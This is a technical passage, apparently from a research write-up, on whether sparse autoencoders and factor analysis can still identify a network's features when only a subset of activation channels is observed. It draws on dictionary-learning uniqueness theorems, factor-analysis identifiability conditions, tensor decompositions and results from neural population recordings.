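Most atoms will lose some of their length but keep a direction of their own. Whether an SAE still represents such a feature depends on the sparsity penalty. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, write the objective of dictionary learning with the squared error halved. With an L1 penalty it is

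½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Halving the error moves the threshold in the earlier one-atom calculation from λ/2 to λ. Suppose that the truncated atoms are orthogonal to each other, so that the loss splits into a separate term for each one. A feature with strength z and retained norm r reaches the observed channels as a vector of length zr. A retrained SAE can represent it with a unit-length atom in the same direction, and the best code c minimises

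½(zr − c)² + λc.

The solution is c = zr − λ if zr > λ, and c = 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 has a code of 2 in the full view, 0.5 at a retained norm of 0.5, and 0 at a retained norm of 0.3.

This holds exactly only if the atoms are orthogonal after the deletion. Atoms that are orthogonal in the full view may not stay orthogonal. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are orthogonal, but deleting the second channel makes them parallel.

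The threshold is higher if the observer truncates the full-view dictionary without rescaling its atoms. The atom then has length r instead of 1, so each unit of code contributes less to the reconstruction but incurs the same penalty. Minimising ½(zr − cr)² + λc gives a positive code only if zr² > λ. The feature of strength 3 with a retained norm of 0.5 is now inactive, because 3 × 0.25 is less than 1. Rescaling the truncated atoms to unit length restores the condition zr > λ.

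Because a feature's strength varies between inputs, its weak occurrences are usually lost first. If its strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2λ, the code is active on 61% of the feature's occurrences in the full view. That share falls to 37% at a retained norm of 0.5 and to 0.7% at 0.1. A feature with a retained norm of 0.1 might still have an atom, but the atom would be active too rarely for a training run to learn it reliably.

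Some of this loss occurs only because λ is kept fixed. If every atom has a retained norm of 0.5, halving λ restores the original threshold exactly, as does doubling the activations before training. When retained norms differ, no single value of λ can compensate. A value low enough to keep a feature with a retained norm of 0.1 also lets in noise that the full-view penalty would have removed. TopK has no λ, and a loss that affects all atoms equally doesn't change which ones it selects, because their ranking stays the same.

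### Where an unrepresented feature goes

A feature without an atom still contributes zr to the observed activation. That contribution either stays in the residual, which the SAE fails to reconstruct, or leaks into the atoms of other features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that determine which happens. His objective is twice the one above, with non-negative codes, unit-length atoms and a bias, so λ has the same meaning.

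Let u be the unit direction of the missing feature, s its activity minus its mean, and σ² the variance of that activity. If the dictionary is optimal, −⟨w, u⟩ must lie within the range that λs/σ² takes on inputs where w is inactive, for every atom w. This condition comes from comparing two effects of adding some of the missing feature's activity to the code of w. Doing so reduces the error if the two directions overlap, but increases the L1 penalty, mostly on inputs where w was inactive.

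A simple case gives the condition a more usable form. Suppose the missing feature is active on a share p of inputs, independently of w, and always with the same observed strength a = zr. The feature can then stay in the residual only if

−λ/(ap) ≤ ⟨w, u⟩ ≤ λ/(a(1 − p)).

For a rare feature, the lower limit hardly matters and the upper limit is about λ/a. When a = 4λ, any atom whose cosine with the feature exceeds about 0.25 begins to activate on inputs that contain only the missing feature, and its direction then shifts towards u. Halving the observed strength to a = 2λ raises the limit to about 0.5. When a is below λ, the feature can stay in the residual whatever the cosine.

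Leaking is therefore a problem for partly observed features. The atom a₃ has no component in the two remaining channels, so it cannot disturb a₄. A feature with a retained norm of 0.5 can disturb others if the dictionary is too small to include it or if training fails to find it. It can even change an atom that has lost none of its own coordinates, which a list of retained norms would not show.

Features that depend on each other leak more readily. Suppose the missing feature is "labrador" and the dictionary has an atom for "dog". Labrador is never active when dog is inactive, so s has a single value on those inputs and the permitted range shrinks to a point. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary must absorb some of the labrador direction into the dog atom, even if the two directions are orthogonal. Reducing the retained norm makes the leak smaller but does not in general prevent it.

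Several weak features can also share an atom. Under another of Dorrell's conditions, an additional atom cannot lower the loss if the residual is at most λ long on every input. For a single feature, this matches the threshold zr ≤ λ. But four orthogonal features, each with zr = 0.6λ, leave a residual of length 1.2λ when they are active together. An SAE with spare capacity could lower its loss by learning one atom for the combination, even though each feature alone is below the threshold.

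The same theory suggests that close atoms need not merge. For two sparse, independent features, Dorrell's condition on pairs of atoms allows any cosine, so an optimal dictionary could keep truncated atoms separate even at a cosine of 0.95. But two features that are never both inactive are unstable if their atoms point in similar directions. A study of missing channels should therefore record both how often features occur together and how similar their truncated atoms are.

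Dorrell used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small to test the condition on pairs. Among 14 million pairs of atoms, he found no violations on the SAE's training text. Violations appeared when he applied an SAE to other layers, to French or German text, or to code, and they became more common as the layer or text grew less similar to the training data. Missing channels might cause a fixed dictionary to fail in a similar way, but these experiments did not vary the set of channels. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they assume the best possible code for each input, which an ordinary SAE encoder does not always find.

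### Features on many channels and features on one

If an observer has 1,024 of 4,096 channels, chosen at random, the average squared retained norm is 0.25 for every atom. The variation around that average depends on how many channels the atom uses. The values in the table are for atoms with equal weight on each channel they use.

| Channels the atom uses | Chance that the observer has none of them | Squared retained norm (mean ± standard deviation) |
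|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 ± 0.43 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| 16 | 1% | 0.25 ± 0.11 |
| 64 | about 1 in 100 million | 0.25 ± 0.05 |

A one-channel feature survives intact with probability 0.25 and otherwise disappears. An atom spread over thousands of channels almost certainly keeps about half its length, so with a fixed λ its threshold roughly doubles. Spread atoms also become harder to tell apart. The typical cosine between two random spread atoms rises from 0.016 in the full view to 0.031 in the partial view, which roughly doubles the interference from every other active feature relative to the signal.

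Doubling such small cosines will rarely make two atoms merge. With 32 other atoms active at similar strengths, the combined interference is typically √32 × 0.031, or 0.18 of the signal, compared with 0.09 in the full view. Strong features should remain easy to recognise, but interference from them may hide weak ones.

In real residual streams, a few coordinates have values far larger than the rest. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) studied these coordinates, called massive activations, in *Which the Eye Fears*. They counted a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median coordinate at the same position. The four models they studied, with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters, each had only 5 to 10 such coordinates, with values of up to about 3,900.

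A random quarter of the channels would include none of these coordinates with a probability of about 24% if there are 5, and 6% if there are 10. Because squared error gives great weight to large values, an SAE trained without them might fit the remaining channels better than a full-view SAE does. The network itself may rely on them less than their size suggests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that later layers keep writing to these coordinates but read them weakly, which they call "read-blindness". The term is rather strong, since by their measure, even in the layer where the weight is lowest, the value projection (one of the matrices through which attention reads the stream) gives a typical massive coordinate 28% to 43% of the average squared weight.

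### When the observed channels determine the dictionary

Retained norms and cosines show what becomes of known atoms. Someone who learns from the partial view alone also needs to know whether a different dictionary could explain the same data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, answer this for data without noise. Let the dictionary have n atoms and every code at most k non-zero entries. Their main condition is that SD must be injective on sparse codes:

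SDz = SDz′ implies z = z′, for all z and z′ with at most k non-zero entries.

The difference between two such codes can have up to 2k non-zero entries, so any 2k columns of SD must be linearly independent (or all n columns, if n is smaller than 2k). If this spark condition holds and the codes are varied enough, any other dictionary of n atoms that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active atoms per input, is the same as SD up to the order and scale of its atoms. The codes are also the same, up to the matching changes of order and scale.

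The spark condition can hold only if |O| ≥ min(2k, n). *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with that many rows satisfies it. For common SAE settings, with k between 32 and 150, the minimum is only 64 to 300 channels.

But having enough channels does not guarantee that a particular dictionary satisfies the condition. In the example with a₁ to a₄, the observer has the two channels required for one active atom at a time, but the condition fails because two columns of SD are parallel and another is zero. "Almost every" excludes such exact coincidences, but they occur whenever a dictionary has features confined to one channel and such a channel is missing. Avoiding a coincidence by a small margin helps little. If the second coordinate of a₂ were 0.01 instead of 0, its truncated direction would differ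 from that of a₁ by about 1°, which a little noise would hide.

When atoms vanish or merge, the theorems can still apply to the smaller dictionary that remains. In the example, that dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Hillar and Sommer illustrate the theorem with a compressed projection instead of deleted channels. In their example, a random matrix compresses 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural images to half the number of dimensions. The atoms learned from the compressed data look like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches produces the familiar dictionary of localised, oriented stripes that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. A partial-view dictionary that is hard to interpret may therefore still have accurate codes.

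Another example is closer to a fixed set of missing channels, because electrodes in a brain record from the same few places throughout an experiment. In the rat hippocampus, neighbouring neurons respond to different locations, so researchers had thought the pooled electrical signal at each electrode carried little information about where the animal was. Sparse dictionary learning on these signals found components that each responded to a particular place and together covered the whole environment.

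### Why the codes must be varied

The proof relies on having many samples with the same active atoms. Suppose there are ten atoms and each sample has two active. The samples in which atoms 1 and 2 are active lie in a plane. A rival dictionary of ten atoms has 45 possible pairs, so among 46 such samples, at least two must use the same rival pair. If those two samples are not parallel, they determine the plane, and the rival pair must span it. The same argument applies to atoms 2 and 3. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of atom 2, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction.

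Ten overlapping pairs, arranged in a circle, are enough to cover all the atoms. With 46 samples for each, the total is 460. The general bound by Garfinkle and Hillar is

N = n(k − 1)·C(n, k) + n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from n. For the same case, a deterministic construction by Hillar and Sommer needs k·C(n, k)², or 4,050 samples. A random one needs only (k + 1)·C(n, k), or 135, and succeeds with probability one for a given dictionary without noise.

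The argument fails if a feature occurs only together with another. For example, every group of active atoms that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so the groups' subspaces never intersect in the labrador direction alone. Garfinkle and Hillar require that, for each atom, the groups containing it have no other atom in common. Hierarchical features violate this condition, and Dorrell also finds them unstable in optimal dictionaries.

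Garfinkle and Hillar, however, require independence only for the atoms in any two groups that occur in the data, rather than for every set of 2k atoms. In their example with six atoms, the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth, so the full spark condition fails for k = 2. The data still determine the dictionary if the atoms are arranged in a circle and only neighbouring pairs are active. Missing channels may thus make some combinations of features ambiguous without affecting the recovery of single atoms, provided that no two groups in the data jointly contain an ambiguous combination. Parallel atoms always violate this weaker condition too, because each belongs to some group.

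For language models, the bound on samples is far larger than any practical dataset. With 16,384 atoms and k = 32, it is about 10¹⁰⁵, while the largest of the SAE experiments described above used 10¹⁰ tokens. That many samples would be sufficient, but probably far fewer are necessary. In simulations with small problems, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of the samples the theorem requires. The number a large SAE would need is unknown.

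### Noise and coherence

Real activations never fit a sparse model exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the error in the recovered atoms grows at most linearly with the error in the reconstruction. If a rival dictionary reconstructs every noiseless sample to within ε, then after reordering and rescaling, each of its atoms lies within C₁ε of the corresponding column of SD, provided that

ε < L₂(SD)/C₁.

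If each sample has noise of length at most η and the rival fits the noisy data to within η, then ε is at most 2η. C₁ depends on the dictionary and the codes. L₂ measures how close any two columns are to being linearly dependent. For two unit-length atoms with cosine c, it is √((1 − |c|)/2), which falls from 0.71 for orthogonal atoms to 0.22 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.07 at 0.99. L₂ also cannot exceed the smallest retained norm divided by √2.

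If each feature occurs alone, the truncated atom of a feature of strength z has an error of at most ε/z. The atom's length is its retained norm r, so the error in its direction depends on ε/(zr). With ε = 0.1 and z = 2, a retained norm of 0.5 limits the directional error to about 6°. At a retained norm of 0.05, the error can be as long as the atom itself, and the direction could be badly wrong.

L₂ is a worst case over the whole dictionary, so one barely observed atom can rule out the guarantee for all the others. It is more useful to leave such atoms out and treat their contributions as part of the noise. The theorem then covers the remaining atoms, with a larger ε.

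Checking the spark condition for a given matrix is NP-hard, and Garfinkle and Hillar note that no efficient way of calculating their constants is known in general. Coherence gives a test that is easy to compute. Take any 2k unit-length atoms and form the matrix of their inner products. It has ones on the diagonal, and no other entry is larger in absolute value than the coherence μ. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. The atoms are independent if this is positive, which means that

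k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

At μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active atoms. At μ = 0.2 it is exactly 3, and the guarantee covers only two. Applying the test to a partial view requires first rescaling the truncated atoms to unit length.

The doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 is realistic. For 16,384 random atoms, the largest of the 134 million pairwise cosines is about 0.09 in the full view of 4,096 channels and 0.18 in a partial view of 1,024. The guarantee would cover up to six active atoms in the full view and three in the partial view. SAEs typically have at least 32 active atoms, so the guarantee does not apply to them even when no channels are missing.

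Recovery may still be possible when the test fails, because coherence reflects only the worst pair of atoms. A single merged pair raises it to 1 however well separated the others are. For a random matrix, the compressed-sensing requirement mentioned earlier, a constant times k·log(n/k), is much weaker. With 16,384 atoms and k = 32, k·log(n/k) is about 200, so a quarter of a 4,096-channel residual stream would be enough if the constant is below about 5. This estimate is idealised because trained atoms are not random vectors, and it does not apply to one-channel features.

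### From the theorems to trained autoencoders

The uniqueness theorems apply to every solution that is sparse enough and fits the data closely enough, but they do not guarantee that training finds one. Hillar and Sommer explicitly leave open the question of when dictionary learning converges, and a simulation in Zhou and Klindt's *Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests that this gap matters.

In one experiment, researchers trained linear encoders to predict labels that depended on sparse variables through a compressed measurement chosen to satisfy the spark condition. A supervised method that searched for sparse codes recovered the variables almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested, so the encoder's output contained the information needed to recover them. Unsupervised dictionary learning did not fully extract that information. The average correlation between its recovered variables and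 the true ones was about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and it declined notably as more became active.

The same paper shows why a narrow network is a poor substitute for a wide one with missing channels. Zhou and Klindt prove that if a network has fewer dimensions than the prediction task requires, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In their tests of such networks, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones every time. Deleting channels from a finished network doesn't change the remaining ones, so a linear model of all the channels still holds for those that remain. A network trained with only those channels would probably represent its features differently.

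The sparsity limit k can also be too high. The zero-loss solutions that Tang and colleagues describe, which recover no true features, need at least two active atoms for each feature. If only one atom were active, perfect reconstruction would force it to point in the feature's direction. Setting k to the true number of active features therefore rules out many such solutions. When some features vanish from the partial view, fewer are active on each input, so a TopK SAE with the same k can use the extra atoms to split a surviving feature. Lowering k to account for the missing features may give a fairer test of whether the others survive, although how much to lower it is unknown.

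An L1 penalty has a related problem, since it measures total activation instead of the number of active atoms. Suppose two orthogonal features are active with strengths 3 and 4. The total activation is 7 if each feature has its own atom, but only 5 if a single atom points along the sum of the two features. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is wide enough, the optimum represents each input with a single atom pointing in that input's direction. An SAE that keeps its full-view size after many features have vanished has more spare atoms for such combinations. Agreement with the full view could then fall even for features that the observed channels represent well.

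Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers dictionaries with too many atoms, but its guarantee weakens quickly. If ten atoms are visible, their active pairs form a circle, and the learner uses twelve atoms, the theorem guarantees that eight of the ten are recovered, given somewhat more samples. In the same arrangement with 16,384 visible atoms and k = 32, each extra atom reduces the guaranteed number by 31, so about 530 extra atoms, or 3% of the dictionary, remove the guarantee entirely.

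Finally, atoms can merge even when no channel is missing. Tang and colleagues give an example with two orthogonal features, two channels and an SAE that allows one active atom. One atom points halfway between the features and activates for both, while the other never activates. The reconstruction is poor, but the gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so training can stop there. The truncated cosine helps distinguish this kind of merger from one caused by deleting channels. If two full-view atoms have a cosine of 0.99 in the observed channels, the missing channels probably explain why they merge after retraining. If their cosine is 0.1, the training run is more likely the cause.

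## How many channels a shared factor needs

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries rely on sparse codes. Factor analysis, an older method, does without sparsity and uses only the variances of the channels and the covariances between them. After subtracting each channel's mean, its model is

x = Λf + ε.

The vector f holds q shared factors, the matrix Λ holds the loadings (how strongly each factor affects each channel), and ε is noise that is private to each channel. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, the covariance matrix of x is

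ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of private variances. All the covariance between different channels therefore comes from shared factors. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, give mental tests as the most familiar application: each channel is the score on one test, and the factors are abilities that affect several tests.

The columns of Λ correspond to the atoms of a dictionary, but the model has fewer factors than channels, so it cannot represent superposition. However, it shows exactly how many channels must share a cause before an observer can recognise it.

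Deleting channels removes the matching rows of Λ and entries of Ψ. The other loadings stay the same, because the covariance between two channels does not depend on which other channels are observed. Principal component weights, however, can change. Suppose three channels, each with a variance of one, share a factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The first principal component weights the first two channels in the ratio 1.07 to 1 when all three are included, and exactly 1 to 1 when the third is deleted. The ratio of their loadings is 1.33 to 1 in both cases. Comparing principal components before and after a deletion can therefore suggest that the relationship between the remaining channels has changed when it has not.

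### One factor and three channels

The covariances in this example are 0.48 between the first and second channels, 0.40 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third. Each is the product of two loadings. Anderson and Rubin's formula for one factor combines them so that everything except the first loading cancels:

λ₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

The first loading is therefore 0.8, and the other two follow in the same way. Only the overall sign of the factor remains arbitrary.

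With just the first two channels, the observer has one covariance and two unknown loadings. The pairs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.5) both have a product of 0.48, and the private variances can adjust to keep each channel's total variance at one. Any first loading from 0.48 to 1 fits equally well, so the factor could explain anything from 23% to 100% of the first channel's variance. More samples would not narrow this range, because every value in it is consistent with the exact covariance matrix.

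A factor that affects only one observed channel produces no covariance between channels. Anderson and Rubin count such a factor as part of that channel's error, because the two have the same effect on the data. Sparse dictionary learning can sometimes separate them, since a rarely active feature and steady noise have differently shaped distributions.

A fourth channel makes the one-factor model testable, because the model then requires the covariance products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ to be equal. Anderson and Rubin call these equalities the tetrad conditions. Three channels give no such conditions, so a single factor fits many sets of covariances that several causes produced.

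Requiring three channels is stricter than requiring the feature to be visible. The table assumes the observer has a random quarter of the channels.

| Channels the feature affects | None observed | One or two observed | Three or more observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 8 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 16 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 32 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 99% |

A feature on four channels is usually partly visible in the observed channels, but the covariances rarely determine its loadings. Features spread over many channels easily pass the test, though each loading may be small. If every loading is 0.1, each covariance is 0.01. The sampling error of a covariance between two nearly uncorrelated channels is about 1/√N for N independent samples, so measuring a covariance of 0.01 to within 10% takes about a million samples. That is a modest number of tokens for a language model, but far more samples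 than most neural recordings provide.

### The row-deletion condition

For several factors, Anderson and Rubin prove that the covariance matrix determines Ψ, and determines Λ up to a rotation, if deleting any one row of Λ leaves rows that contain two disjoint submatrices of rank q. This condition requires at least 2q + 1 channels. For one factor, it requires at least three non-zero loadings, so that two remain whichever row is deleted.

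The proof extends the one-factor formula. Take a channel i and two separate groups of q other channels, each with linearly independent loadings, and consider the block of ΛΛᵀ with rows for the first group and i, and columns for i and the second group. The block has q + 1 rows and columns but a rank of at most q, so its determinant is zero. All its entries are known covariances between different channels, except for the shared variance of channel i. Solving for that variance and subtracting it from the channel's total variance gives the private part.

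The row-deletion condition is sufficient but not necessary. Anderson and Rubin cite an example with three factors that has exactly one solution with only six channels, one fewer than the condition requires. Counting equations and unknowns suggests that 100 factors might need only about 115 channels, whereas the condition requires 201. This count is only a rough guide because the equations may not be independent.

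*Global identification of dynamic panel models with interactive effects* (2025) argues that, with enough channels whose loadings are unrestricted, the condition fails only for exceptional loadings. If the loadings are sparse, the positions of the zeros also matter. According to *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025), almost all values of the non-zero loadings satisfy the condition if their positions allow two full-rank submatrices after every deletion.

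Loadings can be uncertain even when each factor affects many channels. Suppose two factors load equally on the first four of six channels, while only the first affects channel 5 and only the second affects channel 6. Each factor affects five channels. But if the fifth row is deleted, only the sixth distinguishes the factors, so the remaining rows cannot contain two disjoint submatrices of rank 2. The difference between the factors appears in just two channels, so its loadings are as uncertain as those in the two-channel example. *When it counts* (2023) recommends checking a given matrix directly by deleting each row in turn and looking for the two submatrices.

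*Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) gives a stronger version in which the test must hold after deleting any s rows. A full view that meets this version can lose any s − 1 channels and still satisfy the original condition. With 4,096 channels, 300 factors and loadings without special structure, any 601 channels would be enough. The stronger version also applies when an analyst fits up to s − 1 factors too many. Some rotation then turns the extra factors into specific factors, each of which affects a single channel and is equivalent to private noise.

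### Why individual directions remain ambiguous

Even when the covariances determine ΛΛᵀ, they do not determine the columns of Λ. For any orthogonal matrix R,

Λf = (ΛR)(Rᵀf),

and the new factors Rᵀf are also uncorrelated with a variance of one. If f₁ and f₂ stand for "French" and "legal text", the combinations (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 explain the covariances equally well. If all the factors and the noise are normally distributed, no other statistic can help, because the means and covariances describe the distribution completely. The data then determine the subspace that the factors span but no particular direction within it.

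Sparsity removes this freedom to rotate the factors. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs. With the original factors, an average of 0.10 entries are active per input. With the rotated factors, both entries are normally active whenever either original factor is, which raises the average to 0.195. A sparse coding method therefore favors the original factors, and the sparse uniqueness theorems formalize this argument.

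Other departures from the normal distribution can serve the same purpose. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal distribution's. If two independent factors both have an excess kurtosis of κ, the two rotated combinations above each have κ/2. Independent component analysis uses such differences to find the original directions. When κ is zero, as for normal factors, excess kurtosis is the same in every direction.

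Sparse loadings can also help, since a rotation usually replaces zeros in Λ with nonzero values. But deleting channels can remove the rows that contain the useful zeros. If one factor affects channels 1 to 4 and another affects channels 3 to 6, an observer who has only channels 3 and 4 is left with no zero loadings.

### Common inputs that the model omits

Anderson and Rubin call uncorrelated private terms a crucial assumption. Deleting channels preserves it, because removing matching rows and columns from a diagonal covariance matrix leaves a diagonal matrix. However, the assumption can fail if the model omits an input that affects several channels.

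In the three-channel example, an unobserved unit h, independent of the factor and with a variance of one, could also feed the second and third channels. Their apparent private terms would then be b₂h + ε₂ and b₃h + ε₃, with a covariance of b₂b₃. If b₂b₃ is 0.15, the covariance between these two channels rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the one-factor formula gives loadings of 0.65, 0.73 and 0.61 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The fit is still exact, so the error cannot be detected from the covariances of these three channels.

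Adding a fourth channel with a loading of 0.7 makes the problem detectable. Two of the tetrad products are 0.168 and the third is 0.252, so a single factor no longer fits. An analyst would probably add a second factor for channels 2 and 3. These channels do share a second cause, but the new factor may not correspond to any feature that the network represents. Its loadings also can't be determined from only two channels.

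Normalisation could create such spurious factors in language models. Transformers commonly divide an activation by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. If an unobserved coordinate becomes very large, all the normalised channels shrink together. Let g be the common multiplier, and suppose that it varies independently of the channels. Two otherwise uncorrelated channels with means μᵢ and μⱼ then acquire a covariance of

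μᵢμⱼ · Var(g),

as if a factor had loadings proportional to the channel means. This calculation does not say how large the effect is in practice. It also applies only to activations recorded after normalisation.

### Data with a third dimension

The rotation ambiguity can also disappear if the observer records the same inputs under several conditions, such as successive checkpoints during training. Suppose each feature keeps its direction and its pattern across inputs, but its overall strength changes between conditions. The value for channel i, input j and condition k is then

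x(i, j, k) = Σ a_f(i) b_f(j) c_f(k),

where the sum runs over q features. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, a tutorial, contrast such three-way arrays with ordinary matrices. Without further constraints, a matrix has a unique decomposition only if it has a single component, while a three-way array has one under mild conditions.

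Suppose one feature doubles in strength between two conditions while another does not change. A rotated component would mix the two features in different proportions under each condition, so it could not keep a fixed direction. If both features doubled, the proportions would stay the same and the rotation would remain ambiguous.

Kruskal's condition for uniqueness uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Let A, B and C hold the features' directions, input patterns and strengths across conditions. The decomposition is unique, up to order and scale, if

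k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2q + 2.

For 12 features with independent input patterns, k_B = 12 and the right-hand side is 26. With six conditions and k_C = 6, the channel mode's Kruskal rank k_A must be at least 8, down from 12. Eight channels are therefore enough if the truncated directions have no special structure. The row-deletion condition needs 25 channels and would still leave the rotation undetermined. With 12 suitably varied conditions, k_A could fall to 2, but with only two conditions it would have to stay at 12.

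Sidiropoulos and colleagues note that Kruskal's condition is sharp, in that some decompositions just beyond the bound are not unique, although many others are. They also give a theorem under which four channels are enough for almost all arrays of the size in this example. But uniqueness still requires k_A to be at least 2, and k_A falls below 2 if any two truncated atoms are parallel.

Kruskal ranks depend on the worst group of columns. If three of the 12 truncated atoms lie in one plane, k_A drops to 2 and the condition fails, even if all the other atoms are independent. A more recent criterion by Lovitz and Petrov, described and extended in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026), checks each group of features separately. For every group of n ≥ 2 features, the numbers of dimensions their vectors span in A, B and C, each reduced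 by one, must add up to at least 2n − 1. For the coplanar group, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, exactly the required value. If the observer has at least 11 channels and there is no other special structure, the remaining groups also pass, so the decomposition is unique even though Kruskal's condition fails.

Wang and Yuan show that the positions of zeros can establish uniqueness in further cases when all components are non-negative. This might apply to spike counts or ReLU outputs, but atoms in the residual stream generally have negative coordinates. The fixed-direction assumption is also strong for training checkpoints, because learning can change a feature's direction as well as its strength.

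### What neural recordings show

Neuroscientists who record from a small fraction of a circuit have a fixed, partial view of it. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) tested how the results of factor analysis change as the sample grows. They recorded from three electrode arrays in the primary visual cortex of two anaesthetised macaques, for 20 to 30 minutes per array, while the monkeys faced a plain grey screen. The arrays picked up 118, 88 and 82 units (single neurons or small groups of them), and the researchers chose 80 at random from each array. They counted spikes in one-second bins, which they called trials, and used up to 1,200 trials.

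They measured shared dimensionality, which is the number of modes (eigenvectors of ΛΛᵀ) needed to explain 95% of the shared variance, and percent shared variance, which is the percentage of a neuron's variance that the factors explain, averaged over neurons. One can be high when the other is low. For example, a single strong influence on every neuron gives one dimension but a high shared variance, while many weakly linked pairs give many dimensions but a low shared variance.

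In the visual cortex, shared dimensionality kept rising as the researchers added neurons or trials, so 80 neurons and 1,200 trials were not enough to find all the factors. Percent shared variance stayed roughly constant. Recordings with 80 neurons and 400 trials averaged 4.3 shared dimensions and 52% shared variance. The first mode explained over 60% of the shared variance, mostly because many neurons increased or decreased their activity together.

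To test whether the modes themselves changed with sample size, Williamson and colleagues compared analyses of 20, 40 and 60 neurons with the analysis of all 80. They truncated every set of loadings to the same 20 neurons, found the five leading modes of each, and measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by those modes. The most dominant modes changed little. The variance explained by the five modes fell by about 18% as the sample grew, far less than in one of the simulated networks described below.

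This is good evidence that a small sample can capture the main shared fluctuations, but it has some limits. All the analyses of an array used the same recording, so they shared some sampling error, which probably increased their agreement. The researchers also could not compare 80 neurons with the whole circuit.

Williamson and colleagues simulated two networks, which allowed larger samples. Each network had 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons, and they sampled the excitatory ones. In the clustered network, the excitatory neurons formed 50 groups of 80, with a connection probability of 0.49 within a group and 0.19 between groups. In the other network, the connection probability was 0.2 for every excitatory pair.

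| Result | Clustered | Non-clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dimensions, up to 80 neurons and 1,200 trials | rise with neuron count | 0 |
| Shared dimensions, 500 neurons and 10,000 trials | about 22 | about 99 |
| Percent shared variance, 500 neurons and 10,000 trials | about 90% | about 20% |
| Fall in variance explained by the top five modes, from 80 to 500 neurons | 9% | 61% |

In the clustered network, shared dimensionality levelled off at roughly 100 neurons, and the five leading modes were nearly identical with 80 and 500 neurons. In the non-clustered network, dimensionality was still rising at 500 neurons, and the leading modes kept changing. With 80 neurons from the non-clustered network, the analysis needed at least 5,000 trials to detect any shared structure. A result of zero factors can therefore mean that the shared variance is weak and the recording is short.

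The visual cortex behaved more like the clustered network, but neither network reproduced the first cortical mode, in which most neurons rise and fall together. The researchers also found no clear clusters in the recordings.

Shared dimensionality also depended on which neurons were sampled. Fifty neurons, one from each cluster, gave a shared dimensionality of 22.5, about the same as a random sample of 500. Samples from fewer clusters generally gave fewer dimensions, but percent shared variance stayed stable, even when all 50 neurons came from one cluster. Someone who recorded from only a few clusters could therefore explain most of the variance in those recordings and still miss most of the factors.

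Bittner, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons*, sampled 750 neurons of one type from the same kinds of network. In the clustered network, excitatory neurons had about 24 shared dimensions and inhibitory neurons about 247, although shared variance was high for both, at 91% and 80%. In the non-clustered network, they had 139 and 347 shared dimensions, with shared variances of 21% and 60%. Two samples of equal size can therefore give very different estimates of how many factors a network has.

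### Limits of the comparison with artificial networks

Part of the variability in spike counts is random and private to each neuron, which the ε term in factor analysis is suited to model. A transformer's activations are essentially determined by its input. Variance that looks private when only some channels are observed may therefore come from features that also affect unobserved channels, and it can become shared when the observer adds those channels. Williamson and colleagues point out that the same can happen in the brain. Some variance there would still remain private however many neurons they recorded.

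Random sampling works best when the neurons are statistically interchangeable, because an average over a large enough sample then approximates the average over the whole population. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) call this "benign subsampling" in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*. Coordinates with massive activations in residual streams are clearly not interchangeable with the rest. If one coordinate has a value of 3,900 and each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a value of 1, the large one supplies more than 99.9% of the squared length, so an average of squares depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes it.

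Some averages can also stay stable while a dictionary changes. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues discuss representational similarity, which compares the activity that different inputs produce, averaged over neurons. Rotating the whole neural code changes how every neuron responds but leaves these similarities unchanged, so stable similarities are weak evidence that individual atoms are stable.

The cortical results also concern a few dominant modes, whereas an SAE may have thousands of rarely active atoms. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 10 adds a variance of only about 0.1 along its direction, the same as a continuous fluctuation with a standard deviation of 0.32. The five leading modes could therefore be the same in every subset of channels even if many such features were lost.

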